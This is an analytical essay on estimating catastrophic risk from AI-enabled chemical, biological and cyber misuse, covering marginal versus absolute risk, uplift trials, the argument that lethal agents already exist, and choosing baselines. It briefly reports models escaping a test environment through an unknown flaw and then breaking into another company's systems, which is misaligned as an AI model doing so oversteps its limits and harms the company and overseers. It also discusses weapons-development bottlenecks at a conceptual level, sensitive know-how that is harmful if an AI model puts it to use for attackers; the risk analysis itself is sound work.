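# Marginal uplift and absolute risk in estimating catastrophe from AI-enabled misuse

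## Marginal risk, absolute risk and uplift defined

AI systems can explain scientific procedures, write software and help people solve technical problems. Most of this use is legitimate, but the same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers call this danger misuse risk, as distinct from accidents and from AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. Companies and governments try to estimate it, mainly to decide which models are safe to release and what protections they need.

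An estimate of catastrophic risk from AI-enabled misuse can measure either marginal risk or absolute risk. Marginal risk is how much a particular AI system adds to the danger that people already pose without it. Absolute risk is the total danger, whatever its sources. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions, because a system may add almost nothing to a danger that is already intolerable, or it may multiply a danger that stays negligible.

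### Four quantities

An estimate of marginal or absolute risk must specify an event and a period, such as a deliberate attack killing more than 1,000 people somewhere in the world within the next year.

- **R1**, the absolute risk with AI, is the probability of that event in a world that has the AI system in question. It covers every route to the event, including attackers who never use AI.
- **R0**, the absolute risk without AI, is the probability of the same event in a comparison world that lacks the system and is otherwise the same.
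- **R1 − R0** is the marginal risk.
- **R1 / R0** is the relative risk.

R0 depends on the comparison world, such as one with no modern AI or one that already has every rival model, so a marginal risk without a stated baseline has no definite meaning. Marginal risk can also be negative if a system helps defenders more than attackers.

Probability is only half of what most people mean by risk. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, defines risk as a composite of the probability of a harm and its magnitude. The simplest composite is expected harm, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, and it changes the picture a good deal. Here are two invented cases, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic:

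| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the attack happens | 1,000 | 10 million |
| R0, per year | 1 in 10 million | 10 in 10,000 |
| R1, per year | 5 in 10 million | 11 in 10,000 |
| Relative risk | 5 | 1.1 |
| Marginal risk, per year | 4 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extra expected deaths per year | 0.0004 | 1,000 |

Case A looks worse than case B if only the relative increase in probability is considered. In case A, the AI system makes the attack five times as likely, and the expected loss is one death every 2,500 years. In case B, it raises the probability by a tenth, and the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year.

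The difference and the ratio are related by R1 − R0 = R0 × (R1/R0 − 1), so converting a ratio into a number of lives requires the baseline risk, R0. For example, a drug that halves the risk of a stroke spares one patient in ten if the risk was two in ten, but one in ten thousand if it was two in ten thousand. The ratio may be much the same for both groups of patients, which makes it useful for applying a result from one group to another, but a patient weighing the side effects needs the difference. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), the current version of a reporting standard for randomised trials that dates from 1996, calls for both absolute and relative effect sizes for yes-or-no outcomes.

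In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) write that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence. This is right about ratios and comparisons of what two models can do, but less convincing for marginal risk measured in lives. Anyone who has only a ratio needs R0 to convert it into lives, and R0 is hard to estimate because it is the probability of a rare event.

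### Which decision needs which quantity

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know R1 − R0. In case B, withholding the model would prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year but not the other 10,000. The developer then has to weigh that difference against the model's benefits, which require a separate estimate.

Spending on general defences depends on R1. Suppose a government can buy better disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment that together cut the risk in case B by a fifth, regardless of the attacker or the tools used. The programme saves 2,200 expected lives a year, and AI accounts for only 200 of them. An official who considered only the marginal risk would undervalue the programme by a factor of eleven.

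Society's exposure is tolerable if R1 is within a set limit. If the limit were one chance in 10,000 per year, case B would have exceeded it before the AI system existed, while case A would stay far below it even after the fivefold rise. So R1 can exceed the limit without AI being the cause, and a small marginal risk does not mean the world is safe enough.

None of these decisions depends on the relative risk alone. It is mainly useful as a step in a calculation, when a study has produced a ratio and someone has a baseline to apply it to.

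### Uplift

Most of the experimental evidence about AI misuse concerns uplift rather than marginal or absolute risk. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with AI, compared with the same person without it, and researchers measure it on tasks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people working with the AI system. Their measure is a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the score of people with AI and H is the score of people without it. A U of 1 means the AI made no difference. If unaided people score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

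Like any ratio, the flag doesn't show the size of the absolute change, so it is the same whether AI raises the success rate from zero to 1% or from zero to 90%. Uplift on one task may also not carry over to another. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from the think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno recounts that non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, while a 153-person trial of actual laboratory work found no significant effect.

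Even a large, well-measured uplift describes only what a volunteer can do in a test. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause mass harm, what else they would need and who would stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons. AI systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but the report finds substantial uncertainty about how much they raise overall risk.

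### Threat models and the stages of an attack

To estimate risk from uplift, analysts begin with a threat model, which specifies an attacker, a weapon and a route to harm. NIST uses the term "threat profile" and says it should cover the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the AI model and how harm would follow. One capability can belong to several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a national intelligence service would both like a tool that finds software flaws automatically, but they would use it differently.

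Musheno compares an attacker's path to a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. Each attacker starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise, equipment or staff, and AI may add others. The same model can bring a trained expert with a laboratory to the gate but leave a novice far below it. It may do little for a state programme that already had every rung.

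In broad terms an attack passes through five stages:

1. **Intent.** Someone wants to cause mass harm and decides to try.
2. **Acquisition.** The attacker obtains the necessary knowledge, materials and equipment.
3. **Production.** The attacker turns them into a working weapon.
4. **Delivery.** The weapon reaches its targets.
5. **Effect.** People come to harm, in numbers that depend partly on how well medicine and public authorities respond.

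The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance of completing the first stage, times the chance of completing the second given the first, and so on. Help at one stage therefore adds little absolute risk if nearly everyone fails at another. NIST similarly notes that harm often requires a chain of tasks, that AI may help with only some of them, and that existing controls on physical materials may matter more than the model does. But if a model helps at several stages, the effects multiply, and a model that makes an attack look feasible may also draw in people who would not otherwise have tried.

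### How marginal risk entered AI policy

The idea of comparing a new technology with what it replaces predates AI policy. Williams and colleagues cite nuclear energy and European transport regulation, where the GAMAB principle (named for its French initials) requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

The term "marginal risk" came into AI policy through a dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose release cannot be reversed. In October 2023 an American executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on their benefits and risks. In a Stanford policy brief that December, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that the critical question was how much these models increased risk relative to closed models or existing technology such as search engines.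 They judged the evidence of any such increase "quite limited", but added that this did not mean there was no risk.

Two months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the question into a six-step procedure adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They tried it on two kinds of misuse: automated searches for software flaws and fake sexual images of real people.

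1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the way it would happen and the likely attackers with their resources.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** This is R0, in words. Hackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before open AI models, and people had Photoshop.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Against hackers these include layered security and rewards for people who report flaws. Against fake images there are takedown schemes on the large platforms.
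4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. A model that a user can tune to produce sexual images of one particular person creates a new one.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** Defenders can use AI to find flaws too. Image models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop their spread, though platforms can still act against versions built for abuse.
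6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

Using this procedure, Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk from open models was low for software flaws and considerable for fake images. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The one on biological weapons contained no account of the existing risk and no evidence of marginal risk. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

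These verdicts date from early 2024, and the sixth step shows how the one on software flaws could become outdated. That verdict depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment and had then broken into another company's systems. Those models came from a closed developer, so the episode does not overturn a finding about open models, but it makes the assumption much harder to take for granted.

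Some early readers took "marginal" to mean "slight" and objected that a company defrauded of millions by a deepfake would hardly call the risk low. The researchers replied that they meant risk compared with closed models and with technology like the internet, and that they were not calling the risk low. For fake images, they found that the marginal risk was large.

They also say that the procedure cannot weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, so it cannot settle a release decision on its own, and that it does not cover unforeseen dangers.

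The US government quickly adopted the term "marginal risk". When the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, asked for public comments for its report, many respondents urged it to consider marginal risk, including Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology and from open models already in circulation. NTIA conceded that current evidence could hardly show whether a risk met all three conditions, and that proof of a danger might arrive only after the model responsible had been released.

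The more detailed NIST draft of January 2025 applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", and it advises developers to estimate that risk against the tools attackers already have. It also advises them to consider how many malicious actors there may be, what motivates them and how well society could defend itself, none of which is measured by testing a model.

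## The argument that lethal agents already exist

A common reason for doubting that AI adds much to the danger of chemical and biological weapons is that the weapons already exist. States made nerve agents by the ton in the twentieth century, and scientists have described the deadliest toxins and pathogens in the open literature. An attacker can choose from these known agents (toxic chemicals, toxins and pathogens whose lethality is already documented) and has no need of a computer to invent another. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

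1. Scientists have already documented agents lethal enough for a mass-casualty attack.
2. The obstacle for attackers is producing and delivering an agent, not designing one.
3. So AI that designs new agents adds little to what attackers can do.
4. So the catastrophic risk from AI is small.

The argument works well against the fear that software will make a massacre possible by inventing a new poison, but it is much weaker for pathogens that spread from person to person. Its conclusion about catastrophic risk doesn't follow even if all its premises are true.

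### Forty thousand predicted poisons

The best-known dispute over this argument began with an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company in 2020 to speak about how people might misuse software like its own. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try such misuse themselves.

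Urbina and colleagues' program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule gains points for predicted activity against a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity earned points too, and steered the search towards compounds like VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents ever made. Using open data and a 2015 Mac, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold in less than six hours. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data had included none of these nerve agents. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that they would be more toxic than VX.

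Urbina and Ekins had only predictions about the new molecules. They were uneasy about what they had done and stopped there. They did not narrow the list by further computation, check whether anyone could make the molecules, or make or test any of them.

The reappearance of VX partly supports the method, because it shows that the search had reached a region of chemistry that contains real weapons. It does not confirm that anything on the list is worse than VX. In the LessWrong discussion *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, a commenter who designs drugs with similar models wrote that they are good at finding relatives of known drugs but much less good at finding better ones, because predictions of unusual strength fall outside the range where the models are reliable. The commenter also expected the list to hold very few agents significantly stronger than the best available,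 because researchers had already studied this class of compounds very thoroughly, often in secret.

The fullest statement of the existing-agents argument is von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022), which appeared a month after Urbina and colleagues published their result. Von Csefalvay agreed that the tools were open to misuse and said that anyone in the field could have done the same in a few hours with about $100 of computing time. But he thought the threat was almost entirely theoretical, because toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs, and a model that predicts toxicity can't reliably predict whether anyone could make the substance affordably and in quantity. His main argument was that nobody needs a nerve agent more lethal than VX. He added that even the much older mustard agents are effective enough, that a familiar agent gives its user some deniability, and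 that the standard antidotes would work as well against a new nerve agent as against an old one.

Rosenzweig (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, drew the opposite inference from the same experiment. Drug companies routinely turn computer predictions into real substances, and he saw no reason why this would be less feasible for poisons. That inference is hasty, because a drug company has a trained workforce, willing suppliers and factories that operate in the open. Chris Bassil, in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, used the comparison with medicine more carefully, arguing that problems with stability, raw materials and manufacturing, along with regulatory oversight of every step, partly explain why AI has not produced miracle drugs and would also hinder a poisoner, at least in the near term.

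Two outside experts who spoke to Scientific American also disagreed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, said that in these programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work. Fertig's point applies to attackers who would otherwise have spent time looking for a new agent, but von Csefalvay claims that hardly any attackers would do that.

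The chemist Derek Lowe focused more on what would restrain attackers than on whether they needed the molecules. Urbina and colleagues had suggested ethics training, guidelines and a hotline for reporting abuse. In commentary quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *it's about ethics in drug discovery* (2022), Lowe accepts such measures but finds them "thin comfort", because people who truly want to use these weapons will ignore them. If he is right, protection has to come from the practical difficulty of making and using a weapon, or from the small number of people who want one.

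News coverage has tended to drop the word "predicted". Vice's *Researchers Flip Pharmaceutical AI to Create 40000 Biowarfare Agents* reported that the model had generated "40,000 chemical warfare agents entirely on its own". The number was still in use in September 2026, when the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review published *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, whose full headline translates roughly as "The day AI gives birth to bioweapons: the shock of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours". The summary calls them toxic molecules, not weapons, and adds that many scientists consider current safeguards sufficient. But MegaSyn's output consisted of chemicals, which cannot infect anyone, so the figure is weak evidence about biological weapons.

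### How lethal is lethal enough?

Whether known agents are sufficient depends on the size of the catastrophe. They are clearly sufficient for an attack that kills a thousand people. In the First World War, as Asimov Press notes, poison gases that chemists today regard as crude caused more than a million casualties. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, point to Russia's continuing use against Ukraine of chloropicrin, which armies also used in the First World War. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while this goes on. They accept that the worries about AI may be valid, but do not want them to displace attention to Cold War weapons until someone has produced a threat assessment that goes beyond proof of concept.

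Small groups have also carried out attacks with available agents. In 1984, the Rajneeshee sect contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, a case discussed in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hundreds of people fell ill and nobody died, though the sect was trying to incapacitate people, not kill them.

Known agents may be unable to kill a large part of humanity. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says viruses tend to be either highly lethal or highly contagious, but not both. Ebola can kill up to 90% of the people it infects, but it spreads only through close contact. Measles is the most contagious virus known and kills a small share of the people it infects. If this trade-off holds generally, an attacker who wants to kill thousands of people has plenty of known agents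 to choose from, but one who wants to end civilisation may have none.

Anyone who claims that existing agents are lethal enough should say what use they have in mind. Von Csefalvay was writing about nerve agents on a battlefield or in a terrorist attack, and his argument is persuasive for those uses, but his reasons don't apply to the worst pandemics that people worry about.

### What held Aum Shinrikyo back

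The usual test of the claim that production and delivery are the hard part is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and common estimates put its spending on chemical weapons at around $30 million. Its chemists made sarin, a nerve agent that German scientists had discovered in the 1930s, so they did not need to invent one. The cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 and injuring thousands. A fourteenth victim of the subway attack died in 2020.

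The death toll was terrible, but it was small for a nerve agent released in crowded trains. The cult had made poor-quality sarin and released it crudely. Its biological programme caused no known deaths, although it also used known agents, anthrax and botulinum toxin.

All this supports the claim that design was not the obstacle. But much of what stopped the biologists was ignorance, which is more awkward for the rest of the argument. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) reports that the head of the biological work, Seiichi Endo, had a doctorate in virology but apparently misunderstood a basic point about how the toxin relates to the organism that makes it. With anthrax, Endo had a harmless strain and the relevant published protocols, but never managed to make the strain dangerous. Sandbrink thinks the most likely reason is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical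 know-how that people gain from laboratory work and that written protocols usually leave out.

Other programmes had similar trouble. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a food microbiologist who tried to learn about anthrax on the job. Iraq had the right equipment but failed at one stage of anthrax production, and Sandbrink again suspects that it lacked expertise.

An AI system can supply some of that expertise. Sandbrink judged that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could already explain the point about the toxin that Endo's team had missed, and that a future AI laboratory assistant might have helped with the anthrax. Nobody can check what would have happened, and a correct explanation is not the same as laboratory skill, which controlled trials would have to measure. But the difficulty of production doesn't mean that AI can't help, because production may be hard for reasons that advice can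 partly fix.

Suppose a group has a 95% chance of finding a suitable agent among known ones, a 1% chance of producing it and a 50% chance of delivering it. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.48%. A perfect design tool would raise the chance of finding an agent to 100% and the overall chance to 0.5%, a relative increase of about 5%. An assistant that raised the chance of production from 1% to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten. In general, if the chance of success at a stage is *p*, help at that stage can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*.

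The existing-agents argument is right that known agents push *p* for design close to 1, but they don't change *p* for production. If nearly everyone fails at production, AI has the most room to raise the risk there.

It is unclear how much of that room AI could use. In Portside, Jetelina says experts don't know how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, access to equipment and time for repeated trial and error. AI mainly helps with knowledge, and Jetelina expects physical work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

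AI might also reduce the number of people a weapons programme needs. Sandbrink notes that the covert Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams and pass on knowledge while maintaining secrecy. Most non-state attempts have come from tightly organised groups such as Aum and the Rajneeshees, which could keep a larger team together. If AI systems directing laboratory robots eventually let two or three people do the work of twenty, looser groups and even individuals could attempt what only a cult or a state could organise before.

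### New weapons for experts and old weapons for more people

Sandbrink's main contribution is to distinguish two ways AI could make biological weapons more dangerous. It could raise the ceiling of harm, so that the most capable attackers can do more harm than anyone could before, or it could widen access, so that more people can do what only a few could before.

Sandbrink argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly widen access, because they explain existing knowledge to people who lack it. Biological design tools, which are trained on data such as genetic sequences to design proteins or other biological agents, mainly raise the ceiling of harm. They are most useful to people who already have laboratories and expertise, since optimising a pathogen would be new research that needs repeated rounds of design and testing. Sandbrink worried most about the two in combination,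 with design tools raising the ceiling and language models putting the result within reach of many more people.

The existing-agents argument addresses only the first worry, that AI could help design new agents. VX is already lethal enough that there is good reason to doubt a slightly better nerve agent would change much. The argument does not reduce the worry about access, which covers VX and everything else that experts already know how to make. A long list of documented agents leaves less for a design tool to add, but it also increases the number of agents a chatbot could help a novice obtain.

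A more lethal agent can also increase expected deaths without changing the probability of an attack. Suppose that the chance of a successful biological attack is 1 in 10,000 per year with or without AI, but that a new agent made possible by AI raises the death toll from one million to ten million. The marginal risk of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people is zero, but expected deaths rise from 100 to 1,000 a year.

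Sandbrink wrote in 2023 that the danger from a higher ceiling was still mostly in the future, but it has come closer since then. In March 2025, the US National Academies reported on three abilities: designing toxins and other biological molecules, modifying known pathogens to make them more harmful, and designing a virus from scratch. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, the Academies considered the first already possible with current or near-term tools. In September 2026, Guerra wrote in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists had recently used AI to produce novel viruses.

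The novelty of AI-designed viruses is disputed. Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, says in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already outperform experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways. But he also says the tools can't invent viruses from scratch. He and Guerra may agree on the facts, since a virus can be new without being a new kind of virus.

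Kaelber's most useful evidence is about the cost of design rather than the power of what is designed. For the comparable task of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, so one person could make no meaningful progress in a year. By 2025 about half worked, and a small team could make progress cheaply. The best proteins improved far less than the success rate did.

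This makes it harder to separate ceiling from access, because a tool that reduces failed attempts helps a small team more than a large one that could always absorb the failures. It also makes the claim that "design is not the obstacle" doubtful for engineered viruses, where design was a serious obstacle until recently, though the claim still holds for anyone content to use a known virus.

### What a new agent could add

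Greater lethality is only one reason to want a new agent. Von Csefalvay conceded in April 2022 that attackers would be interested in a chemical weapon that had new effects, didn't depend on internationally controlled substances, or escaped the usual methods of detection. He did not think the computational models of the time helped with any of these. Unlike his point about the lethality of VX, that judgement needs to be reassessed as the software changes.

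The concession matters because many existing defences rely on lists. Governments restrict exports of named agents, and companies that make DNA to order compare requests with known dangerous sequences. Sandbrink expected design tools to make it easier to create agents that match nothing on such lists, possibly in the near term. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, CSIS similarly judges that DNA screening will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time. Both recommend better screening, and Sandbrink suggests that it could predict what a sequence does instead of checking it against a list.

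If a new agent can evade controls on materials, help with design also makes acquisition easier. The claim that design tools add little because design is not the obstacle wrongly assumes that the two stages are separate. The size of the effect depends on how well the existing controls work. If they are already easy to get around, an agent that evades them makes less difference.

New agents could also change who wants a biological weapon. States have generally found these weapons unattractive because they are unpredictable and may harm the side that uses them. The United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, Sandbrink notes, and Iraq never used its own, probably because it doubted that they would work and feared retaliation. A more predictable agent, or one that affected only certain places or populations, would reduce that reluctance. Nobody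 has shown that such an agent is feasible. But these governments already have the laboratories and staff, so a change in their motives could matter more than technical help.

Some evidence suggests that people do want more than the known agents offer. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which, according to Kaelber, users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. According to Portside, one case may have had ties to a state or military research group. Anthropic banned the accounts. Five cases are weak evidence of how common such requests are, and no evidence of whether the work would have succeeded. But they do count against von Csefalvay's remark that it is hard to imagine anyone with a strong reason to pursue new agents, although he was writing about chemicals and most of these cases concerned viruses.

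### Why pathogens that spread are different

The existing-agents argument began with chemical weapons, and its claim about production and delivery fits them best. A chemical harms only the people it reaches, so to harm ten times as many, an attacker needs roughly ten times as much of it or a much better way of spreading it. Both require money, equipment and people who might reveal the plan. Anthrax and botulinum toxin are similar because they don't spread readily from person to person. Sandbrink expects biological design tools to help less with these agents because the bottleneck is large-scale production and delivery, which takes engineering experience.

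A transmissible pathogen multiplies in the people it infects, and they spread it. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of transmission. The size of the outbreak therefore depends far more on how well the pathogen spreads, and on how people and governments respond, than on how much of it the attacker had. Sandbrink concludes that the agents posing the greatest security risks might be more accessible than less dangerous ones.

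Even if a lethal agent already exists, an attacker would still have to obtain or build it and keep it viable. Kaelber insists that AI will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. An altered virus may also spread poorly, because natural selection has already acted on a great many variants and the trade-off between lethality and contagiousness is hard to overcome. Sandbrink thinks design tools might eventually overcome it, which would allow pathogens substantially worse than anything in nature. Jetelina considers it an open question whether engineered pathogens would be more or less dangerous than natural ones.

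Chemical mass murder is difficult because it requires large factories and elaborate dispersal, but that difficulty is not a safe guide to how hard it would be to start a pandemic. Aum's failures with sarin offer little reassurance about pandemics because the cult never had a pathogen capable of causing one.

### Willing and able

Lethal agents have existed for a long time, yet few people have used them to kill on a large scale. This may be because many people want to but can't, or because hardly any of the many people who could do it want to. The two hypothetical worlds below each have one successful attack per century on average.

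| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| People willing to attack, per year | 100 | 0.02 |
| Share of the willing who are able | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Attacks per year without AI | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attacks per year if AI makes half of the willing able | 50 | 0.01 |

Suppose world A has many would-be killers, but almost all of them lack the means to carry out an attack. World B produces one would-be killer every 50 years, who has an even chance of being competent. Before AI arrives, both worlds have the same absolute risk of one attack a century, and a few decades without an attack would look the same in either. If an AI system then raises the share of would-be killers who are capable to half, attacks in world A rise from one a century to about one a week. The rate in world B doesn't change, because half of its would-be killers were already capable.

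The figure of 50 attacks a year is for an absurdly powerful AI system, but a far weaker one would still matter. If it enabled only 1 in 100 of the people willing to carry out an attack, world A would have one attack a year, a hundred times as many as before, while the rate in world B would hardly change. Even someone who thinks world A is unlikely has reason to worry. A person who thinks world B is nine times as likely as world A should expect about 0.11 attacks a year with this weaker system, which is eleven times the original rate. Nearly all of that expected rate comes from the one-in-ten chance of being in world A.

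The example shows that the usual premise of the existing-agents argument weakens its conclusion. People who make the argument usually say that production and delivery hold attackers back, as in world A. But the conclusion that AI adds little follows much more easily in world B, where the main constraint is that few people want to kill. Von Csefalvay observes that well-funded groups have long been able to search for new chemical agents by computer, and that little has come of it. That is reassuring if the groups didn't want such agents, but not if they wanted them and got stuck at a later stage, because AI might help there.

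Someone can hold both views consistently if they believe that the obstacle is production and delivery, and that would-be attackers lack materials, equipment and manual skill that no AI system can provide. AI would then enable almost none of the people willing to attack, and world A would stay as it was. Kaelber's point about the supply chain supports this position for people with no access to a laboratory. It gives less support for a trained biologist who has access and lacks one piece of expertise, and the argument most needs to be true for attackers of that sort.

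The real world has features of both. Sandbrink believes that very few people want to cause maximal, indiscriminate harm, as in world B, but Aum wanted to and lacked the skill, as in world A. The two quantities also affect each other. Al-Qaeda became interested in chemical and biological weapons after Aum's attack in 1995, but according to Sandbrink it seriously tried to get anthrax only after American officials had publicly warned about bioterrorism. A chatbot that made an attack look feasible could also prompt people to try. Most of them would fail, but in world B, where half of those who try succeed, doubling the number of willing people would double the number of attacks.

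### From small uplift to small risk

Even if all these objections fail and AI adds nothing to what attackers can do, the absolute risk may still be far too high, because the known agents that make a design tool redundant are a large part of that risk. Anyone who cites these agents to show that AI's contribution is small must also count them when judging whether the world is safe.

The existence of lethal agents reduces the uplift from AI help with design, by a lot for nerve agents and by less for viruses. It doesn't show how much AI helps with acquisition, production and delivery, which researchers have to measure separately.

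Arnold and Mauroni, like Kaelber, avoid the mistake when they discuss known agents, and do not treat the age of the threat as a reason to relax. Arnold and Mauroni want the American government to rebuild its expertise on the weapons that states already have, and note that the Defense Department's budget for chemical and biological defence has been roughly flat for 20 years. Kaelber thinks that defence against AI-designed viruses should rest mainly on the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, with a few AI-specific measures added. That ability would be worth funding in world A, in world B and in a world without AI.

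## Choosing the baseline for comparison

The argument from known agents measures AI against a baseline of what attackers could already do. When von Csefalvay made it in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, that baseline was textbooks, journals and ordinary software. In December 2026, attackers can also download capable AI models. Anyone assessing a new model therefore has to decide whether the baseline includes those models, and this choice can affect the result more than anything about the new model.

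Suppose that after a new model is released, the annual chance of an attack killing more than 1,000 people is 13 in 10,000. The table compares that figure with the risk in five possible worlds without the model. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Comparison world | Risk per year, in 10,000 | Marginal risk, in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks, no modern AI | 10 | 3 |
| The technology of 2023 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
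| Nothing better than the developer's previous model | 12 | 1 |
| The best models already public | 12.8 | 0.2 |
| The models that past progress would have led people to expect | 13.2 | −0.2 |

The marginal risk ranges from 3 in 10,000 to slightly below zero, even though the model and the absolute risk after its release are the same in every row.

### What each baseline measures

Search engines and textbooks are the traditional baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a UC Berkeley paper by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), observes that uplift studies on weapons and hacking typically compare a model with internet searches, explicitly or implicitly. This comparison is good for identifying a model that merely repeats public information, but it doesn't show whether another model would have given the same help.

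A fixed baseline year keeps the comparison constant as technology changes. The usual choice is 2023, but GPT-4 came out in March of that year, so marginal risk measured against 2023 leaves out whatever help GPT-4 already provided.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is easy because the developer has both and can run the same tests on each, but the result depends on the release schedule. If a company raises a test score by half in one release, the comparison shows a 50% increase. If it makes the same gain over five releases in equal percentage steps, each comparison shows an increase of only about 8%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* makes a broader comparison of this kind, describing Anthropic's model as a step up over earlier leading models at a time when they were already improving fast.

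Human experts are another kind of baseline, which the table omits because it covers only worlds without the model. Testers compare a model's performance on a task with an expert's. AISI, for example, runs models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model that completes the attack could do the work of an expert whom an attacker can't recruit. This baseline also stays roughly the same when a rival developer releases a new model. Raman and colleagues still advise against waiting until a model reaches expert level, especially if the developer plans to publish its weights, and suggest a threshold about halfway to that level.

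### The disappearing AI-free control group

A pre-AI baseline used to be easy to arrange. Researchers gave one group a search engine and another a chatbot, then compared how well the groups performed. Search engines now place AI-written answers above their ordinary results, so a group given only a search engine also has access to AI.

The volunteers have changed as well. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, biologists now acknowledge using large language models almost as much as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They use the language models for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and coding.

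Suppose 10% of people can complete a task with 2022 search engines, 25% with today's search engines, and 30% with a new model. A trial run today would find that the model adds 5 percentage points over internet search. AI's total contribution since 2022 would be 20 points, so a reader who took "internet search" to mean search as it was in 2022 would underestimate that contribution by a factor of four.

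To approximate a pre-AI baseline, researchers can switch off the AI features and supervise the control group, but people who rely on AI every day may do worse without it than they would have in 2022. That would exaggerate the uplift, while what they have already learned from AI would make it look smaller. Researchers can also reuse results from older trials, but those involved different people and often different tasks. Over time, researchers will increasingly have to estimate the pre-AI baseline because they can't observe it directly.

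### Ahead of the trend

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. Critics suspected the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the leading scores since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks tested whether a model could build an exploit, a working attack on a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

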